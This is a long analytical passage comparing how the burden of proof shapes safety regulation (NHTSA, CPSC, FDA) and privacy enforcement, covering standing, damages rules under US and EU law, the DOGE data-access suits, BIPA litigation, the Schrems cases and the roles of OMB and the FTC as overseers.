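NHTSA's announcement, *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, credits its standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 to 2019. The agency's statisticians compare real crashes involving cars with and without a technology, estimate how much it reduces the risk of death, and apply that reduction to each year's crashes. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) also estimates the costs, partly by taking safety equipment apart and pricing the pieces. It puts the total cost at about $1 trillion and the benefits at $17.3 trillion, most of which is the value placed on lost years and quality of life. Counting only economic losses such as wages and medical care, the benefits are $3.7 trillion.

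The announcement overstates the standards' effect, because the 860,000 lives it counts as saved include those saved by equipment that manufacturers installed voluntarily. Simons and colleagues count the two groups separately, and their yearly figures add up to about 552,000 deaths prevented by the standards and 309,000 by voluntary installation.

Mashaw and Harfst criticised an earlier NHTSA study for attributing only 44,483 of the 328,551 lives saved up to 2002 to manufacturers' voluntary improvements. Yet all 18 technologies the study credited with saving lives in passenger cars had appeared before the relevant standard, and 14 were already in at least half of new cars when the standard took effect. The newer study answers much of this objection. Its total for 1968 to 2002 is almost the same, about 331,000, but it credits manufacturers with about 142,000 of those lives. Nobody can check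 either split directly, because it depends on what manufacturers would have done under pressure from buyers and lawsuits alone.

Mashaw and Harfst also point out that deaths per mile would have fallen a lot without this equipment, thanks to better roads, better trauma care and less drunk driving. NHTSA estimated that without it, the 2002 rate would have been 2.18 deaths per 100 million miles instead of 1.25, so most of the fall since the 1960s had other causes. But by the same estimate, the equipment prevented more than four in ten of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred that year.

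### Household products: the regulator makes the case

The Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 created the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which covers about 15,000 types of product. To set a standard, the Commission had to find that it was reasonably necessary to reduce an "unreasonable risk of injury", and courts had to strike down the standard unless "substantial evidence" supported that finding. The drug law also requires "substantial evidence", though the phrase does not mean exactly the same thing there. Under that law the manufacturer must provide the evidence, so the company loses if it is thin, not the regulator.

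The Consumer Product Safety Commission's standard for swimming pool slides showed how hard it could be for an agency to justify a safety rule. A few people had been paralysed after sliding head first into shallow water, so the Commission required warning signs, and a chain across the ladder of some slides. In *Aqua Slide 'N' Dive v. CPSC* (1978), a federal appeals court accepted that the injuries were terrible but put the risk of paralysis at about one in 10 million, lower than the risk of being killed by lightning. It struck down both requirements because the Commission had too little evidence that they would work and had not properly examined how they would affect sales.

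The second major defeat concerned urea-formaldehyde foam, an insulation pumped into the walls of houses. The Commission banned it in 1982 because it could release formaldehyde gas, a suspected cause of cancer. The Commission estimated up to 51 extra cancers per million people exposed. In *Gulf South Insulation v. CPSC* (1983), the same appeals court overturned the ban. The estimate relied on one experiment, in which 103 of about 240 rats developed nasal cancer at a dose far higher than people were exposed to at home. The judges thought 20 more or fewer rats with cancer would have changed the result drastically. They also objected that many of the homes measured belonged to people who had complained, so the readings were probably higher than usual.

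These were reasonable criticisms of the evidence, but very few regulators could have done better, because nobody can run a controlled trial of a suspected carcinogen on families. In 2004 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified formaldehyde as a cause of cancer in humans, which does not prove that the foam was dangerous at the levels found in homes. Under the drug law's burden of proof, the manufacturer would have had to settle that question before selling the foam.

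In 1981 Congress had made the Commission's task even harder. The Commission must now rely on an industry's voluntary standard if the standard would adequately reduce the risk and most companies are likely to comply. Otherwise it has to show that a rule's benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs and that no less burdensome rule would adequately reduce the risk. Commissioner Robert Adler counted nine safety rules issued under this procedure in 32 years.

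The Commission's rule on small, powerful magnets shows what can happen when an agency loses in court. Children who swallow several of these magnets can suffer holes in the intestines. The Commission forced most magnet sets off the market from 2012 and later adopted a rule, but an appeals court threw it out in 2016 because the Commission had not adequately explained its injury figures. Magnet cases reported to US poison centres had fallen by a third while the sets were off the market. They rose more than fivefold after the sets returned, and the Commission adopted a new rule in 2022.

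The Commission has since gone through a period when it could do little rulemaking. President Trump fired three of its five members in May 2025, and a judge briefly reinstated them. One of the two remaining commissioners left in August 2025. The Commission regained a quorum only on 8 September 2026, when the second of two new members took office (CPSC, *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze*, 2026). An appeals court upheld the firings that month (Bicycle Retailer and Industry News, *Appeals court upholds firings of CPSC members*, 2026), and the judge closed the case on 30 November (Bicycle Retailer and Industry News, *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge*, 2026).

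Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* reports that some former staff fear the CPSC is weaker than ever after more than a year of cuts. In October 2026 the CPSC publicised a report in which its inspector general credited the acting chairman with improving its management. Whichever account is more accurate, a weak regulator does more damage under this design than under the drug law. If the FDA stops making decisions, new drugs stay off the market and companies complain loudly, whereas if the CPSC stops, products stay on sale and hardly anyone notices.

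### The burden or the products?

| | New drugs | Cars | Most household products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must justify a requirement | Congress settled it in the statute | NHTSA, for each standard | The Commission, for each rule |
| What the maker must show before sale | Controlled trials that satisfy the FDA | Its own certificate | Usually nothing |
| What happens if evidence is missing | The drug stays off the market | NHTSA cannot add a standard | The product stays on sale |
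| Main measured result | Fewer new drugs, and a smaller share of doubtful ones | About 552,000 deaths prevented by 2019 | Nine ordinary rules in 32 years |

These results are not directly comparable, partly because the products differ. Patients cannot judge a drug by looking at it, and a company with a patent can recover the cost of a trial from years of sales. A small importer of garden chairs could not pay for a similar trial. Cars kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, so even a modest safety improvement saves many lives, while most household products are involved in few deaths.

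But the burden of proof also varies within each field, so we can compare roughly similar products under different burdens. The FDA kept unproven new drugs off the market while some unproven old ones stayed on sale for half a century. NHTSA lost most of its early cases over rules, where it had to show that a technology would work, but won a series of recall cases, where it only had to show that parts had failed.

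Infant products are the best example from the Commission. In 2008, after a wave of recalls of toys with lead paint, Congress ordered the Commission to set standards for cribs, strollers and similar goods at least as strict as the industry's voluntary ones, without requiring the usual findings about costs and benefits. The Commission has since issued more than 20 such standards, compared with nine ordinary rules in the 32 years after 1981. The lighter burden is not the only reason for the increase, because Congress also set deadlines and the voluntary standards gave the Commission a text to start from. Manufacturers must also have an independent laboratory test children's products before sale.

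A lighter burden of proof leads a regulator to act more, but does not necessarily make people safer. NHTSA won its recall cases easily, and manufacturers went on to recall hundreds of millions of vehicles, often under pressure from the agency, but NHTSA never established what the recalls achieved. The standards that saved the most lives were harder to defend, and most of them date from the agency's first years. For infant products, Congress chose a form of proof before sale that costs far less than a clinical trial, such as a laboratory test of whether a crib's slats hold. These tests work for known hazards, but they would not have detected a slow carcinogen in wall insulation. Someone would still have had to pay for years of research to find out whether the insulation was dangerous.

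## Who can sue and what injury they must show

Regulators often lost cases over cars and household products because they had the burden of proof and lacked the evidence. Individuals who sue over privacy violations face a similar problem, since most violations leave little evidence of harm. Even where a statute gives people a private right of action, that right can be nearly useless. A plaintiff without a concrete injury has no standing in US federal court. In other cases, the court may find that the defendant broke the law but award nothing, because the statute allows damages only for losses the plaintiff can prove.

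Suppose a clinic emails a patient's HIV test result to her employer. She almost certainly has standing to sue, because courts have long treated the disclosure of private facts as an injury. But if she keeps her job and pays for no treatment, she has no financial loss to show. Some statutes would give her nothing, some would compensate her for distress, and some would pay her a fixed sum.

### Standing after *TransUnion*

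In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California. The dealer ran a credit check, and the report from TransUnion, a large credit bureau, included an alert that his name matched one on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. The dealer refused to sell him the car.

Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people whose files had similar alerts. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a company that willfully breaks the rules owes each affected person $100 to $1,000, even without proof of loss. A jury awarded the class over $60 million, which an appeals court cut to about $40 million.

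In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that most of the class had no standing to claim damages. TransUnion had wrongly flagged class members as possible terrorists. It sent reports on 1,853 of them to potential lenders, but there was no evidence that anyone outside the company had seen the alerts on the other 6,332. The majority held that Congress can create a right and attach a payment to it, but that federal courts can hear only plaintiffs whose injury closely resembles one that American courts have traditionally recognised. Telling a lender that someone may be a terrorist resembles defamation, while a false alert that stays in the file is more like an insulting letter that is never sent. A risk of future harm may justify an injunction but not, by itself, damages.

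Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting with three liberal justices, argued that Congress had given each consumer a personal right and that violating such a right had always been enough to bring a case. He also doubted that the 6,332 were safe, since reports on more than a fifth of the class had been sent out within seven months. Thomas pointed out that the ruling might mean such claims could be brought only in state courts, which do not have to follow the federal rules on standing.

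### Provable loss under the Privacy Act

The Privacy Act of 1974 lets people sue a federal agency in four situations. If the agency refuses to show someone a record or to correct it, a court can order the agency to do so. People can claim money if an inaccurate record leads to a decision against them, or if any other violation has an "adverse effect" on them, but only if the agency acted intentionally or willfully. The agency then owes legal costs and "actual damages", and "in no case shall a person entitled to recovery receive less than" $1,000. For most of these claims the record must also come from a system that staff search by name or identifier.

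The Supreme Court first examined that proviso in a case about coal miners. The Labor Department had used Social Security numbers to identify black lung benefit claims, and had printed them on hearing notices it sent to groups of claimants, employers and lawyers. Seven claimants sued. The department agreed to stop, and the trial judge dismissed six of the claims for lack of evidence of harm. The seventh claimant, under the name Buck Doe, testified that the disclosure had torn him "all to pieces", and the judge awarded him $1,000. An appeals court reversed the award because he had no evidence of medical treatment, lost income or changed behaviour.

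In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Doe v. Chao* (2004), six justices agreed that Doe should get nothing. Justice David Souter reasoned that a "person entitled to recovery" must be someone with actual damages, because the clause lets people recover only actual damages. The drafting history supported him. The Senate's bill had also allowed "general damages", which courts award without proof of specific harm, but Congress deleted the phrase and asked the Privacy Protection Study Commission to study the issue. In 1977 the commission recommended allowing general damages of up to $10,000 a person, but Congress never did. Someone who suffers an adverse effect can therefore sue, but cannot recover money without proving actual damages.

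Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by two colleagues, replied that Congress would not have used two different phrases to mean the same thing. OMB had told agencies since 1975 that they would owe actual damages or $1,000, whichever was greater. Ginsburg also predicted that claimants would arrange small expenses to qualify, since the majority had suggested that the fee for a credit report or a Valium prescription might count. Justice Stephen Breyer added that Doe's reading would expose the government to little liability, because lower courts already found a violation willful only when the agency had acted in something like bad faith.

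The justices left open whether proven distress could count as actual damages until *FAA v. Cooper* (2012). Stanmore Cooper, a pilot, had told the Social Security Administration that he had HIV when he applied for benefits, but had not told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The two agencies' investigators shared his file, and he lost his pilot certificate. According to a summary by privacy lawyer Lindsey Tonsager, the five-justice majority found "actual damages" ambiguous. They chose the narrower meaning, economic loss, because of sovereign immunity, the principle that people can sue the government only as far as it has consented.

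Sotomayor (2012), dissenting in *FAA v. Cooper* with two other justices, wrote that distress is the main harm from an invasion of privacy, and often the only one. The Privacy Act requires agencies to guard records against breaches that could cause "embarrassment", but under the majority's ruling an agency could deliberately neglect this duty and owe nothing to someone who suffered only embarrassment. Someone with "a $5 hit to the pocketbook" could collect $1,000, while someone with severe mental anguish but no expenses could not. The majority saw nothing absurd in limiting the government's liability to economic loss.

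The dissent is more convincing on the purpose of the Act, since few privacy violations cost the victim money. But the majority relied on a rule of interpretation that protects only governments, so courts can read the same words more generously in a law that covers private companies. Someone suing a federal agency must now show a willful violation, an adverse effect and at least some financial loss.

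### The DOGE record suits

President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) on 20 January 2025 and gave it the task of modernising federal technology. Within weeks, several agencies had opened their databases to its staff. Unions and advocacy groups sued, mostly for injunctions, under the Privacy Act and the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside unlawful agency action.

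Federal judges in Maryland issued two early injunctions. In March 2025 Judge Deborah Boardman ruled for plaintiffs led by a teachers' union. She held that the government had not adequately explained why DOGE needed the data, according to Fortune (2025). An appeals court suspended her order on 7 April, according to Orrick's *Fourth Circuit grants stay pending appeal in federal privacy case* (2025). Ten days later Judge Ellen Hollander restricted DOGE's access at the Social Security Administration, which holds bank details, tax information and medical histories on most Americans. DOGE staff could still use anonymised data, and those who were trained and vetted could see individual records they needed.

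The Supreme Court suspended Hollander's order on 6 June 2025, with three justices dissenting. The majority listed the factors it had weighed and allowed DOGE staff to see the records "in order for those members to do their work". It did not say whether the plaintiffs lacked standing, had a weak case or could wait for a remedy.

The appeal went to all 15 active judges of the Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland and four nearby states. In *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (2026), decided on 10 April, nine of them held that the plaintiffs probably had standing. They compared DOGE's access to intrusion upon seclusion, a traditional wrong that covers opening someone's mail or examining their bank account. They reasoned that *TransUnion* did not bar the claim because it relied on a comparison with defamation, which requires publication,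 whereas intrusion is harmful even if the intruder tells nobody. Judge Toby Heytens compared DOGE to a "nosy janitor" who is handed a patient's private journal by a psychiatrist.

The plaintiffs still lost the injunction, by a different majority of nine to six. A preliminary injunction requires a risk of irreparable harm, meaning harm that a court could not put right at the end of the case. Heytens, writing for three judges on this point, thought a court might still remedy the harm by awarding damages under the Privacy Act or ordering DOGE staff to destroy the data. The other six judges in this majority thought the Supreme Court's order had already settled the matter, but they also agreed with Heytens about irreparable harm. Judge Julius Richardson wrote that if there was a reason money or a permanent injunction could not remedy the harm, "it does not now occur to me".

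### Did the Fourth Circuit rely on a remedy that no longer exists?

The damages Heytens had in mind were probably unavailable to most of the roughly seven million people the plaintiffs represented. The only harm before the Fourth Circuit was the intrusion itself, and under *FAA v. Cooper*, a person whose sole injury is that a stranger could read their medical history cannot recover damages from the government. Heytens quoted the Privacy Act's requirement of an "intentional or willful" violation, but he cited neither *Cooper* nor *Doe v. Chao* when discussing remedies.

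The ruling is easier to defend as a response to the arguments before the court. Heytens wrote that the plaintiffs had made little effort to explain why damages would be insufficient, and judges do not have to make arguments that a party left out. Future plaintiffs might do better by citing *Cooper*.

The other remedy, destruction of the data, did not depend on either case. But the Privacy Act provides for court orders only in disputes over access and correction, so plaintiffs have to seek deletion under the Administrative Procedure Act. That law requires them to challenge a "final" agency action and to have no other adequate remedy in court. In a separate suit over Treasury payment data, unions had standing but lost in March 2026 because they had not shown a final action, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Defeats Unions' Bid to Deny Access to Treasury Payment Data* (2026).

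A deletion order also works only if someone knows where the copies are. In January 2026, after the Fourth Circuit had heard arguments, the Social Security Administration admitted that it had given the trial judge false information. DOGE staff had shared agency data through an outside company's server, and the agency could not determine what data they had put there or whether it remained. One DOGE staff member had also signed an agreement with a political group seeking evidence of voter fraud, although the agency had seen no evidence that he sent the group any data. Heytens called the admissions "alarming" but considered only the evidence that Hollander had when she issued the injunction. Judge Robert King, writing for the six dissenters, objected that this decided the case on facts that everyone now knew were untrue.

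Later in April the Fourth Circuit also declined to reconsider an earlier decision that overturned Boardman's injunction, as Harrison (2026) reported in *4th Circ. Won't Rehear Spat Over DOGE's Agency Data Access*. That left neither Maryland injunction in effect.

### Damages claims and the October 2026 ruling

Meanwhile, five federal employees sued the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps federal personnel records, and the Treasury for damages on behalf of a proposed class. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Nemeth-Greenleaf v. United States Office of Personnel Management*, the government argued that Privacy Act damages require financial loss. The plaintiffs pointed to fraudulent transactions and the cost of protecting themselves against identity theft.

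On 4 March 2026 a federal judge in Washington refused to dismiss the case. He accepted the purchase of identity theft protection as sufficient damages at that stage, according to Law360's *Class Action DOGE Data Privacy Suit Survives Dismissal Motion* (2026). Marr's *DOGE Data Access Lawsuit By Fed Workers Allowed to Move Forward* (2026) quotes his view that the government's admissions about Social Security data had confirmed that the purchase was reasonable. He later declined to reconsider (Law360, *DOGE Data-Privacy Suit Survives Reconsideration Bid*), and by early July 2026 he had not certified a class. These plaintiffs are using almost exactly the route that Ginsburg predicted in 2004. Colleagues whose records DOGE staff saw on the same day, but who bought nothing, would have no claim for damages.

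A judge in Virginia also refused to dismiss a suit over OPM and Treasury data, according to *Challenge to DOGE's Unlawful Seizure of Payment System Data Advances* (2026), a July announcement by EPIC, one of the plaintiffs.

The clearest result so far came in New York, where unions and current and former federal employees sued OPM. Judge Denise Cote granted them a preliminary injunction in June 2025. In December OPM argued that the case was over because DOGE staff no longer had access, but Cote replied that the agency could reverse its new security policies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Must Face Lawsuit Over DOGE Data Access*. On 20 October 2026 she ruled that OPM had broken two provisions of the Privacy Act, on disclosure and security. *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* (Trujillo 2026), written by a lawyer for the plaintiffs at the Electronic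 Frontier Foundation, quotes her finding that the evidence gave "no support" to the claim that a plan to modernise technology had prompted the access.

Twenty-one months after the access began, the plaintiffs have a judgment that it was illegal, but Cote has yet to choose a remedy. The main dispute is whether there will be one. Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want DOGE staff to delete any copies they still have. The Dispute Index's *OPM's DOGE data access broke the Privacy Act, judge rules* (2026) reports that the government argues they need no further relief.

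### Fixed damages in Illinois

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 lets people sue in state court without showing harm beyond the violation itself. A private company must get written consent before it collects someone's fingerprint, face scan or similar identifier. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data, protect it with reasonable care and never sell it. Any "aggrieved" person can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation, $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, or their actual loss if that is higher, plus legal fees.

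Few people sued under the Act in its first seven years. Then a mother sued the amusement park company Six Flags because it had taken her 14-year-old son's thumbprint for a season pass without written consent. The company argued he had suffered no harm. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court unanimously held that he did not have to show any further harm, because losing control over his own biometric data was the injury the legislature meant to prevent. More than a thousand suits followed, many by employees who clocked in by fingerprint.

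*TransUnion* had less effect here than it might have had because Illinois courts do not apply the federal standing rules. A case that fails in federal court for lack of a concrete injury can continue in state court. As a result, some companies that preferred federal court have argued that the person suing them was injured.

Two Illinois Supreme Court rulings in February 2023 increased companies' potential liability under the Act. The first gave people five years to sue under any part of it. The second, *Cothron v. White Castle*, held by four to three that a company violates the Act each time it scans a finger, not just the first time. The hamburger chain estimated that damages for about 9,500 employees could exceed $17 billion. The majority answered that judges could award less and invited the legislature to reconsider the policy.

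Actual payments were far smaller:

| Company | What it did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Suggested tags by recognising faces in photos | $650 million settlement, approved in 2021 |
| Google | Grouped photos by face | $100 million settlement, 2022 |
| BNSF, a railway | Scanned truck drivers' fingerprints at its yards | $228 million judgment in 2022, set aside; $75 million settlement |
| White Castle | Used fingerprints for access to computers and pay records | $9.4 million settlement |
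| Clearview AI | Built a face search engine from web photos | 23 percent stake in the company for the class, approved in 2025 |

Some practices changed too. Facebook made face recognition optional in 2019. In November 2021 it shut the system down and said it would delete more than a billion people's face templates. It cited public concern and unclear regulation, so the settlement was probably only one of several reasons. In a separate 2022 settlement with the ACLU, Clearview agreed to stop offering its database to most private companies nationwide, and to Illinois police for five years. The agreement constrains a company that had left large European fines unpaid, and it helped that an American court could reach it. Nobody seems to have measured how many employers now ask for consent or have gone back to cards.

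Critics say the Act deters too much. A small firm that bought a fingerprint clock and never leaked any data could face a ruinous claim because it had not asked employees to sign a form. The dissenting judges in the White Castle case made a similar point, that liability could be far out of proportion to the harm. Sony did not sell its robot dog in Illinois, and Google turned off face recognition on its home cameras there.

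This criticism is strong against damages for every scan but weaker against the rest of the Act, which mainly requires a notice, a signature and a deletion schedule. These are cheap even for a small employer. In August 2024 Illinois amended the Act so that a person can recover only once when a company repeatedly collects the same identifier in the same way. The amendment also confirmed that an electronic signature is enough. For White Castle's 9,500 employees, one award each would total between $9.5 million and $47.5 million, instead of $17 billion. People can still sue without proving a loss. Federal trial judges disagreed about whether the amendment applied to cases already under way.

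### Article 82 of the GDPR

The GDPR falls between the American federal rules and the Illinois law. Article 82 gives compensation for "material or non-material damage", which includes distress, but sets no minimum sum.

In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the CJEU held that people seeking compensation under the GDPR must prove that an infringement caused them damage, and that an infringement alone is not enough. Austria's postal company had used statistics about people's addresses and other characteristics to estimate which political parties they might like. It linked one man to a party he found offensive, although it never passed that estimate on, and he asked for €1,000 for his upset and loss of trust. The court ruled that national courts could not require the damage to reach some level of seriousness, as Austrian judges had been inclined to do. They could set the amount under national law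 as long as it fully compensated the person.

Later rulings clarified how little harm can count as damage. In 2019 hackers stole data on millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency and put them online. The CJEU held in December 2023 that a well-founded fear of misuse can itself be damage, and that the agency had to prove its security had been adequate. A month later it ruled that a purely hypothetical risk is not enough, in a case where a shop had briefly handed a customer's papers to the wrong person. Germany's Federal Court of Justice went further in November 2024, in a case about Facebook users whose phone numbers strangers had collected and published. It held that losing control over the data was damage in itself, and suggested compensation of about €100.

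Under this approach, most of the people whom *FAA v. Cooper* leaves without compensation would get a little money, but too little to pay a lawyer, so they depend on group procedures. The GDPR lets non-profit organisations act for individuals, and a 2020 directive requires each EU member state to allow some form of collective lawsuit by consumer groups. These procedures still work much better in some countries than in others.

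### One complainant against a transfer system

People in the EU can also enforce the regulation without claiming money. Anyone who thinks an organisation is misusing their data can complain to a supervisory authority free of charge, without having to prove a loss, and can go to court if the authority does not handle the complaint. The precedent predates the GDPR. In June 2013 Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to Ireland's regulator that Facebook was sending his data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could access it. Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, had just revealed the scale of US surveillance.

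The regulator refused to investigate. Facebook relied on Safe Harbour, a scheme in which American companies certified that they followed certain privacy principles. The European Commission had declared the scheme adequate in 2000. Schrems challenged the refusal, and an Irish court referred the case to the CJEU. In October 2015 the CJEU struck down the Commission's decision, on which more than 4,000 companies relied. It held that regulators must examine such complaints and that it did not matter whether Schrems had suffered any consequences.

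The Commission approved a replacement, Privacy Shield, in 2016. Schrems had by then revised his complaint, and in July 2020 the CJEU struck down Privacy Shield too. It found that US law did not limit surveillance to what was strictly necessary and gave Europeans no effective way to go to court. Companies could still use standard contracts approved by the Commission, but had to check whether the receiving country's law undermined them.

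The US Supreme Court heard a challenge to the same surveillance law in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013). It dismissed the case because the plaintiffs, who included lawyers and journalists, could not show that the government had intercepted their communications or was certain to do so, which Schrems could not have shown either.

His victories changed the law more clearly than they changed the flow of data, since most companies switched to the standard contracts and kept transferring data. But in 2022 President Biden ordered intelligence agencies to limit surveillance to what was necessary and proportionate, and set up a body to review complaints from Europeans. The Commission approved a third scheme on that basis in 2023. Philippe Latombe, a French politician, challenged it. The EU's General Court upheld the scheme in September 2025, more than ten years after Schrems's first complaint,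 and Latombe appealed.

### The same leak under four laws

Suppose an organisation carelessly leaves a file on an open server with the names, identity numbers and fingerprints of 1,000 people, and a stranger downloads it. Ten people lose $2,000 each to fraud, and 40 spend $100 each on identity protection. Another 250 can prove that they were badly worried but spent nothing. The other 700 notice no effect. Assume that everyone sues, that dollars and euros are equal, and that the organisation broke the law:

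| Law | Who gets money | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy Act, if the agency acted willfully | The 10 get $2,000 and the 40 get $1,000 | $60,000 |
| Privacy Act, if it was merely careless | Nobody | $0 |
| A US federal law that pays $500, or the actual loss if higher, in federal court | Probably all 1,000, because a stranger has the file | $515,000 |
| Illinois Act, negligent violation | All 1,000 | Up to $1,010,000 |
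| GDPR, at €100 each for distress | The 300 who lost money or can prove worry | €54,000 |
| GDPR, if loss of control is enough | All 1,000 | €124,000 |

The $500 law is imaginary, but the standing rule comes from *TransUnion*. If the company's logs showed that nobody had opened the file, probably none of the 1,000 could sue for damages in federal court, even though the company would have been just as careless. The claims would survive in Illinois but would probably fail under the GDPR, because the remaining risk would be hypothetical.

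The table also overstates what people would collect, because not everyone files a claim. In the Facebook settlement, about 22 percent of some 6.9 million eligible people filed claims, even though doing so took only a simple form. Under the Privacy Act, judges have often refused to let people sue as a class, because each person has to prove their own adverse effect. The 40 people with bills of $100 might then each need a separate lawsuit to collect $1,000. If they won, the government would also have to pay their reasonable legal fees, but a lawyer would first have to take the case at the risk of failing to prove that the agency had acted willfully.

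## Regulators: independence, staff and the power to fine

A regulator can help people who could never win a lawsuit. It doesn't need standing or proof that anyone suffered distress, and a single order can cover everyone in a database. If an organisation leaks the fingerprints of 1,000 people, a regulator can fine the organisation and order it to secure its server, even if 700 of those people never notice any effect.

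Whether a regulator enforces a rule depends largely on its independence, power and capacity. A regulator is independent if the people it oversees cannot dismiss its leaders or overrule its decisions. Its power is what it can force others to do or pay, and its capacity is the staff, money and time it has for the work. Many regulators have some of these without the others. New York City, for example, could fine employers over hiring software, but the department in charge said it had too few resources to go looking for violations.

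### The privacy commission of 1974

The HEW committee advised against a licensing agency in 1973, but several senators wanted something close to one. Their 1974 privacy bill would have put governments and private companies under a federal board that could issue cease-and-desist orders. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Senate Report No. 93-1183* (1974) explains why the committee scaled the bill back before the full Senate voted.

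In the committee's version, a Privacy Protection Commission of five experts could inspect federal databases, subpoena evidence and hold hearings on violations. It would also examine agencies' plans for new databases and warn Congress and the president about bad ones. It could recommend changes but not order them. The committee thought that it had too little evidence to justify broader powers and that people could enforce their rights more effectively through the agencies and the courts.

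But the senators did not think lawsuits were enough. Studies by congressional staff had taken years because agencies delayed and withheld information. The committee rejected the administration's approach, which would "pit the individual against government" with little more than a right to see a file and sue.

The House and the executive branch opposed even the weaker commission and wanted each agency to answer for its own compliance. They largely got their way. Congress kept the commission only as a temporary study group, the Privacy Protection Study Commission. In 1976 Congress voted to raise the group's funding limit from $1.5 million to $2 million, according to *S. 3435*, a memo to President Ford (Cannon, 1976). Congress made OMB permanently responsible for writing guidelines for agencies and overseeing how they carried out the Act. OMB is part of the Executive Office of the President,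 so it answered to the same president as the agencies it oversaw.

### OMB as overseer

OMB issued its main guidelines in July 1975, less than three months before the Act took effect, and asked four other bodies to write the rest, most of which was not ready in time. The Privacy Protection Study Commission found in 1977 that neither OMB nor the other four had since worked aggressively to make sure agencies were complying.

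OMB could object to a database before an agency created it. Agencies had to give OMB and Congress 60 days' notice of any new or altered system of records, but OMB could waive the waiting period. In 1976 agencies asked for waivers for 467 systems. OMB approved 439 and refused two, and the agencies withdrew the others or OMB did not act on them. The notices may still have discouraged some projects. The FBI apparently abandoned a planned system on known or alleged terrorists, and the Navy scaled down a study of the attitudes of staff it was sending overseas.

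In 1980 Congress created the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs within OMB to coordinate how the government manages information (Congressional Research Service, 2004), and the office took on the Privacy Act work. In 2003 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that one OMB employee worked on the Act full time. The 25 departments and agencies that GAO surveyed had about 2,400 systems of records.

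GAO's *Privacy Act* (2003) estimates from the agencies' own answers that compliance ranged from about 70 to 100 percent, depending on the provision. Auditors checked a random sample of the answers against documents or further explanations. Agencies always published the required rule when they exempted a system from parts of the Act. But they took steps for only 71 percent of systems to check that information was accurate, complete and up to date before sending it outside the federal government. Agencies' privacy officials said they most needed more leadership from OMB.

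OMB replied that GAO had wrongly treated every provision as equally important. The objection is fair, but it makes the results look worse, because a missing rule about an exemption rarely hurts anyone, while an employer or state agency that receives a wrong record may act on it. OMB also called the recommendations vague, but in 2005 it told every agency to appoint a senior official for privacy and to report on its privacy programme, and GAO recorded one of its recommendations as implemented.

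Having one employee for 2,400 systems is a staffing problem, and Congress could have underfunded an independent commission too. OMB also has leverage that an outside body would lack, because agencies need its approval for their budgets. Independence matters most when the president wants something that the Act may forbid. When people sued over DOGE's access to personnel and payment records in 2025, the Act's overseer, OMB, answered to the president who had created DOGE. The commission proposed in the 1974 bill could not have stopped DOGE either, but it could have subpoenaed the agencies' records and held public hearings while the lawsuits continued.

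### Broken promises and the Federal Trade Commission

Since the Privacy Act does not cover private companies, the FTC gradually became their main privacy regulator. It relied on a 1938 law against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. If a website promised never to sell its customers' addresses and then sold them, the FTC could treat the broken promise as deception.

In most cases, the FTC investigates and the company settles, often without admitting wrongdoing. The resulting order usually lasts 20 years, forbids further misleading statements and may require outside reviews of the company's privacy programme. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can seek penalties if the company later breaks the order. Facebook accepted an order in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion, about 9 percent of its 2018 revenue, for breaking it.

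The law professors Solove and Hartzog (2016) argue that these settlements work like a body of case law. Hardly any of the cases reached a judgment, but companies study the settlements to work out what the FTC expects. Solove and Hartzog consider the settlements more influential than nearly any American privacy statute. They also reject, with some support, the common view that the FTC only enforces promises. In 2005, for instance, the FTC used its power over "unfair" practices against BJ's Wholesale Club, a retailer with poor data security, without relying on any promise the company had made.

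But the FTC's most reliable weapon needed a false statement, and the principles it promoted narrowed over time:

| Year | Where the list appeared | What an organisation should provide |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | HEW report | No secret systems, access, control over new uses, correction, reliable and secure data |
| 1998 | FTC report to Congress | Notice, choice, access, security, enforcement |
| 2000 | FTC proposal for a law | Notice, choice, access, security |
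| 2009 | An advocacy group's description of FTC practice | Notice, choice, security |

In *Fair Information Practice Principles* (1998), the FTC presented its list as a summary of 25 years of reports and codes from the United States, Canada and Europe, starting with HEW's. The list kept most of the same topics but changed the emphasis. The HEW committee had wanted to stop organisations from using data for a new purpose without consent, whereas the FTC's "choice" could mean a box that a customer had to untick. A year later, the FTC (1999) described notice as the most fundamental principle, since people cannot make choices about practices they have never heard of.

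Websites responded by writing notices. In 1998 only 14 percent of the sites surveyed said anything about how they used personal information, and 2 percent had a full privacy policy. By 2000 the figures were 79 and 62 percent, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group in Washington (CDT 2000). Access and the other practices spread much more slowly. The FTC (1999) told Congress that 10 percent of sites in one survey and 22 percent in another followed all four principles.

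In 2000 a majority of the FTC's commissioners gave up on self-regulation and asked Congress for a law requiring websites to provide notice, choice, access and security. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* called the majority's report "embarrassingly flawed" and their change of mind unwarranted. Congress did not pass such a law, and in 2001 a new chairman, Timothy Muris, said the FTC would put more effort into enforcing existing laws instead.

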